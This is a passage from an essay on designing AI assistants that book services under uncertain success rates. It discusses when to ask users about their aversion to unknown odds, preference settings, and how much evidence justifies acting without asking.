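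Giving an assistant a precise rule may work better than giving it a role. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models decision thresholds to follow and compared their actions with the probabilities they stated. The more capable models came much closer to applying the threshold to their own estimates. A developer who wants the assistant to ignore ambiguity could therefore tell it to book the new firm whenever its estimated success rate is higher than the established firm's. Users could also learn from the instruction exactly what the assistant does.

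### Explaining the choice and asking

Language models do not reliably ask clarifying questions when they should. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to check for ambiguity, but otherwise almost always answered it without asking what the user meant. Models in the Claude family asked for clarification most often. The study was about unclear wording rather than unknown odds, but an assistant that rarely asks what a user means will probably not ask how they feel about an untested firm unless instructed to.

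The assistant usually needs to ask about the user's attitude to unknown odds only if the answer would change the booking. To check, it can work out which service it would book for a user who goes by the best estimate and which for one who goes by the worst case. Here the two services differ, so the booking depends on the user's attitude.

What the assistant then says can affect the person's choice, because people respond to the arguments they hear. A model that nearly always chooses the urn with known odds might argue more convincingly for A, and one that follows expected value might argue more convincingly for B. Developers can reduce this risk by writing both arguments in advance and letting the assistant fill in the figures. For the hard drive, it could say that B's estimated chance of success is 5 points higher, that the estimate is based on a few conflicting reports, and that the true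 rate could be 15 points below A's or 25 points above it.

The assistant should then ask what the user chooses and why. If the user doubts the estimate or distrusts the reports, it can look for more evidence. If they accept the estimate but do not want to depend on it, the assistant should book A, at least for this drive.

The assistant can also ask how much better a new firm's estimated chance would have to be before the user would try it. The user with an α of 0.8 would want a lead of 12 points when the true rate could be 20 points above or below the estimate. This question is easier to answer than one about α, and the assistant can compare the answer directly with B's lead of 5. But the answer applies only to that amount of uncertainty. If the true rate could be 10 points above or below the estimate, the same user would need a lead of only 6.

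### Letting users choose a setting

Asking once about many decisions burdens the user less than asking each time. If one answer covers ten bookings like this one and the assistant starts at 50 per cent, the answer is worth up to 25 points instead of 2.5. This favours the kind of menu that Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend. The menu could offer "established firms only", "best estimate" and a third setting, under which the assistant asks whenever the first two would lead to different bookings.

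Broad settings suit the evidence better than an exact α. Single measurements in the Dutch survey were so noisy that a figure such as 0.83 would mean little. Users who choose as erratically as the survey's noisiest participants may be better off if the assistant asks them about important decisions.

A setting can be too broad, though. A user who chose "established firms only" while thinking of routine repairs might still prefer a new firm for a long shot such as the badly burnt drive. The assistant should state what kind of decision a setting covers and ask again when a very different one comes up. It should also tell users what the default is, because those who never open the settings will get whatever the developer chose.

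### Acting only when the odds do not matter

The most cautious rule lets the assistant act alone only if one service is better at every success rate it considers possible. B could be better or worse than A, so the assistant has to ask the user or find more evidence before booking either.

How much evidence the assistant needs depends on the user. Suppose it finds audited records in which B succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and treats the usual 95 per cent margin of error as the range of possible rates. It would need about 380 past jobs before the whole range was above 50 per cent and even a maxmin user would choose B. The user with an α of 0.8 would switch after about 137. A user who goes by the best estimate would need no more records. An assistant that waits for all 380 will keep asking some users questions whose answers it could have worked out from their earlier choices.

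The rule also depends on how the assistant sets the range. If the assistant includes every rate it can imagine, it will almost never act without asking. If the range is too narrow, it will book B without asking and in effect remove the user's aversion. Developers can check the ranges against later results. If the true rates fall outside the assistant's 95 per cent ranges much more than one time in twenty, the ranges are too narrow.

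The rule can also make the assistant ask unnecessary questions. Suppose B's estimated success rate were 0.45 and the true rate could be anything from 0.25 to 0.65. The assistant would have to ask because B might still be better than A, although both neutral and ambiguity-averse users would choose A. Only someone attracted to unknown odds might want B. Nearly a quarter of the Dutch participants were like this, so the assistant should not rule it out for a new user. But it could safely book A without asking for a user who had already told it to go by the best estimate.
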